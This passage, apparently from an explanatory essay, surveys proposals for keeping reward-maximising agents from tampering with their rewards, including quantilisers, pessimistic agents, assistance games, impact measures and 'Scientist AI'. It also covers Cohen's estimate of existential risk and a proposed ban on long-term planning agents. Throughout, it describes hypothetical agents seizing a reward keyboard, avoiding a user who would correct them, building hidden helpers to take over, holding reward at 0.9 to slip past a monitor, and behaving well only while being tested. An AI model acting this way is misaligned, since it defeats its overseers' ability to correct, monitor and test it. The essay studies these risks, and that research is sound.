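A quantiliser with q at 1 imitates people, and it gets closer to maximising as q shrinks. Suppose one grower in 10,000 would hold a candle under the thermometer. A maximiser that noticed this option would always take it, while a quantiliser with q at 1/100 would take it at most one time in a hundred. In general, a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times a person's. This limit weakens quickly over a series of decisions. A quantiliser that keeps the better half of its options at each of 20 steps can be a million times more likely than a person to take a particular series of actions.

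Developers of language models already do something similar. They start with a model that imitates human text, then train it for reward while penalising it for moving too far from the original. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log( π(a)/β(a) ),

where π is the trained policy and β the imitator. For a quantiliser this equals log(1/q), so a distance of 10, in the units that natural logarithms give, corresponds to choosing from the best 22,000th of what the imitator might do.

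Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* why this can fail even if the people are entirely trustworthy. The agent stays close to a model of people rather than to the people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful model can't predict what a person would do, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take, and the agent can choose one of those.

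They proved a version of this for an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. After any simple event that has never happened before, the agent can switch to a policy that earns almost the maximum reward. The KL distance this requires is limited by the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the reward function and one further number. More training data hardly helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time. As the data grow, the distance that developers can safely allow rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

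Another experiment used a real language model, Mixtral. The trained agent played a teacher, the original model played a student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent was allowed a total distance of 20 from the imitator over the conversation. It learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The first few silences used most of the distance, because after them the imitator predicted more silence. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it judged the original model the better teacher 88.7% of the time.

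In the experiment, an agent used an imitator's uncertainty to behave in a way that the imitator's human examples almost certainly didn't contain. But a silent teacher is much less serious than a takeover, and the researchers acknowledge that their models were too weak to test the whole theory.

Their remedy is an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the person. If three models assign using the candle probabilities of 0, 1% and 5%, the imitator assigns it 0. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, an agent that stays within a finite distance of this imitator will never do anything the person would never do. But nobody knew how to compute a workable approximation, and Cohen and colleagues expected the approach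 to give only "decently-superhuman performance".

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter had earlier applied the same pessimism to rewards, in their agent that leaves the keyboard alone because it judges each plan by its worst predicted outcome. It takes its most probable world models until together they cover a chosen share β of its belief, then follows the policy

π = arg max_π min_ν V_ν(π),

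where V_ν(π) is the value of policy π according to model ν. This breaks the agency premise, since the agent no longer maximises an *expected* value.

Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a step, and the agent gives a 90% probability to the model in which reward is whatever somebody types. Seizing the keyboard would earn 1 a step under that model and 0 under the benign one. Its expected value is 0.9 a step, so a maximiser does it. An agent with β at 0.95 has to consider both models, because the keyboard model alone covers less than 95% of its belief. It sees a worst case of 0 for seizing the keyboard, so it keeps working. But if it gave the keyboard model a probability of 96%, it would consider only that model and seize the keyboard. The builders therefore have to set β higher than the agent's confidence in the keyboard model, and they might not know what that confidence is.

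Cohen and Hutter proved that builders can set the agent's level of pessimism, β, high enough that it probably never causes certain kinds of event for the first time, even if nobody thought to list those events. A pessimistic agent explores too little to learn much by itself, so a mentor sometimes acts for it. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor's help. The main drawback is that nobody can run the exact agent. Cohen and Hutter also cite an earlier experiment in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good. The agent may also avoid beneficial events that have never happened before, such as the first cure for a disease.

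### Two kinds of reward tampering

The designs above change how the agent pursues its goal but not the goal itself. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues tried to remove the motive for tampering, which would make the signal premise false. They distinguish tampering with the *reward function*, the program that turns information into a reward, from tampering with its *inputs*. In the greenhouse, rewiring the circuit so that it always sends a 1 tampers with the reward function, while holding a candle under the thermometer tampers with its inputs.

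An ordinary agent adds up rewards of the form R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in place at that time. The agent can therefore gain by replacing the function. In Everitt and colleagues' design, an agent choosing at time k instead scores every future state with the function in place at time k, so it adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ). The greenhouse agent would then have no reason to rewire the circuit, because the present circuit gives the resulting cold greenhouse a 0.

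In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter compared an ordinary agent with one that judged outcomes by its current reward function. Each agent was supposed to collect diamonds in a small grid with more rocks than diamonds, but it could push words around to change which objects earned a reward. The ordinary agent made rocks earn a reward and collected those. The other agent collected more diamonds, though it earned less reward.

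The drawback of this remedy is that an agent that judges everything by its current function might not want anyone to correct that function. In another version of the grid, the function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who fixes it. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent has no motive to interfere with corrections if it plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions. Such an agent does not avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

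Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't stop the agent from heating the thermometer with a candle, because that function rewards a warm thermometer even when the plants are cold. To prevent this second kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of rewarding the agent according to what it *believes* about the world. An agent that knows about the candle still believes that the plants are cold, so it gets no reward.

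Cohen argues in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that this design works only in a known environment, so designers would have to write a perfect world model by hand. That seems slightly too strong, since Everitt and colleagues let the agent learn its model from observations. But they do require a reward function that reads the agent's beliefs accurately, because otherwise the agent could seek out beliefs that the function misreads. In a neural network, designers would have to find the part that represents "the plants are warm" and be sure that it kept this meaning under pressure from a very capable agent. A weaker version of Cohen's objection therefore still holds, which is that people may not be able to read a learned model well enough.

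### Learning what people want

In an *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised in 2016, the agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are. It treats what the person says and does as evidence of them. Faking this evidence would be pointless because it wouldn't help the agent satisfy the person's actual preferences. Everitt and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only motive for influencing the evidence is to make it more informative. They note that this motive could still lead the agent to forcefully interrogate someone to find out what they want.

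It is harder to specify how the agent should interpret the evidence. The agent never observes people's preferences directly, so it can't learn from experience how those preferences relate to what people do, and the designers have to supply a rule. The usual rule is that people choose an option more often the better it is for them. This describes how people choose when the agent doesn't interfere, but it doesn't cover evidence the agent has corrupted. If the rule counts everything typed on the grower's keypad as the grower's opinion, the agent could type something itself and take it as evidence of what the grower wants. With a wrong rule, the agent might also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

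Letting the agent work out the rule for itself would bring back the proximal model, and Cohen argues in his essay that changing the kind of feedback would not prevent this.

Everitt's earlier work suggests a way round this, in which the agent optimises the reward function that people *would* have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Interfering with the real keypad can't change what people would have typed in that case. Cohen thinks this is the most likely of three related proposals to work, but he expects such an agent to hedge between the distal and proximal models, as an agent would if it had stopped seeing its rewards.

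### Limits on impact, off-switches and monitors

A few proposals target the resources premise or the conflict premise without changing the agent's basic aim. *Impact measures* penalise the agent for changing the world too much, so that more resources would no longer always help. A version by Krakovna and colleagues rewards the agent for keeping a safe starting state within reach. Cohen replies that control over the world is useful for that goal too. Another version, by Turner and colleagues, penalises changes in the agent's own power. Chance events also change that power, so Cohen expects a very advanced agent to build a helper that takes over the world and keeps the agent's power steady.

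He makes a similar objection to agents that plan as though nobody could press their off-switch. Such an agent would have no reason to guard the switch, but a good plan for taking control would keep working after somebody switched the agent off, perhaps because a helper was carrying it out. These objections are convincing against an agent that can already build such helpers in secret, but matter much less for one that can't.

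Cohen is more positive about tools for reading an agent's plans, provided that people use them only to shut down a dangerous agent. Training an agent to avoid detection could teach it to tamper in ways the tools miss. For example, suppose the operators never give a reward above 0.9 and treat any plan with a higher predicted reward as a sign of tampering. An agent trained to avoid detection could seize control of its reward and set it to 0.9.

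### An AI that predicts but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose the design that breaks the agency premise most completely, a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

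A Scientist AI could help with research or act as a guardrail for other systems. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm. If two equally plausible theories put that chance at 0% and 10%, the estimate would be 5%, and a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. This would protect people only if the guardrail could predict the consequences of the agent's plans about as well as the agent could.

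The design gives up autonomy, which is much of what customers pay for. Somebody could restore it by repeatedly asking the system which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Training for accuracy is also less simple than it sounds. Cohen's essay considers a system that learns from examples which statements are true. It might instead learn which statements people would judge to be true, or which ones cause somebody to press the key marked "true". A single mistake in the examples would be evidence against the first interpretation and for the other two. A predictor that learned to forecast human judgement could approve a harmful plan that looked safe to people, but unless it also had goals, it would have no reason to make the plan look safe.

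### Cohen's estimate of the danger

Cohen wrote the essay for a prize competition on AI risk. He concluded that if people deploy human-level AI by 2070, the chance of an eventual existential catastrophe is at least 39%. He reached this figure by listing the ways he thought humanity could survive, giving each a deliberately generous probability, and subtracting the total from 100%.

| Route to survival | Probability |
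|---|---|
| Governments everywhere ban the dangerous kind of agent and enforce the ban | 20% |
| A small group stops everyone else, using weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| A small group does this with a very advanced AI that avoids his argument | 13% |
| Hardly anybody runs such agents carelessly, although they could | 3% |
| People run them carelessly, but every one of them happens to break an assumption | 10% |
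| Total | 61% |

Adding the rows assumes that the five routes are mutually exclusive, which gives the highest chance of survival these figures allow. If the routes were independent instead, the chance of catastrophe would be about 52%.

The first three rows, in which people actively stop other people, account for 48 of the 61 points. Cohen's separate estimates of how likely each of his six assumptions is to fail affect the sum only through the last row. He put that row as low as 10% because it requires every agent to break at least one assumption.

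Most objections to the argument belong in the last two rows. The 3% covers the chance that almost nobody ever builds very advanced agents that plan for the long term, so anyone who agrees with Drexler that AI will develop as a set of limited services should raise it a great deal. Anyone who agrees with Turner that training rarely produces systems that pursue the reward signal should raise the 10%. Raising it to 50% would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 29%, if the routes are independent. Cohen's total therefore shows how the parts of his view fit together, but it gives a sceptic little new reason to share that view.

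The figure for laws could instead be too high. Cohen lists 13 conditions for a worldwide ban, with probabilities from 50% for Saudi Arabia to 90% for the European Union. If they were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be about one in a thousand. He puts the chance at 30% because he hopes countries would act together, then lowers it to 20% to allow for failures of enforcement.

### Banning what nobody can test

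In the University of Oxford's summary of the 2022 paper, Cohen asked whether policymakers could write laws to ensure that nobody ever deploys such agents. In 2024 he proposed an answer in *Science* with the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted governments to forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. Such agents are designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period.

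Many proposals for regulating AI would allow a system that passes safety tests. Cohen and his co-authors argued that tests can't show that a reward-maximising agent is safe, because a capable enough agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The ban they proposed would still allow short-sighted agents, imitators and pure predictors, so developers would have a reason to work on the designs above.

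The definition would be hard to apply to trained networks. A law that covers only systems designed to plan for the long term will miss one that picked up a long-term goal by accident in training. If the law instead covers any system that behaves like a long-term planner, regulators will have to rely on the kind of test that, according to the proposal, they can't trust.
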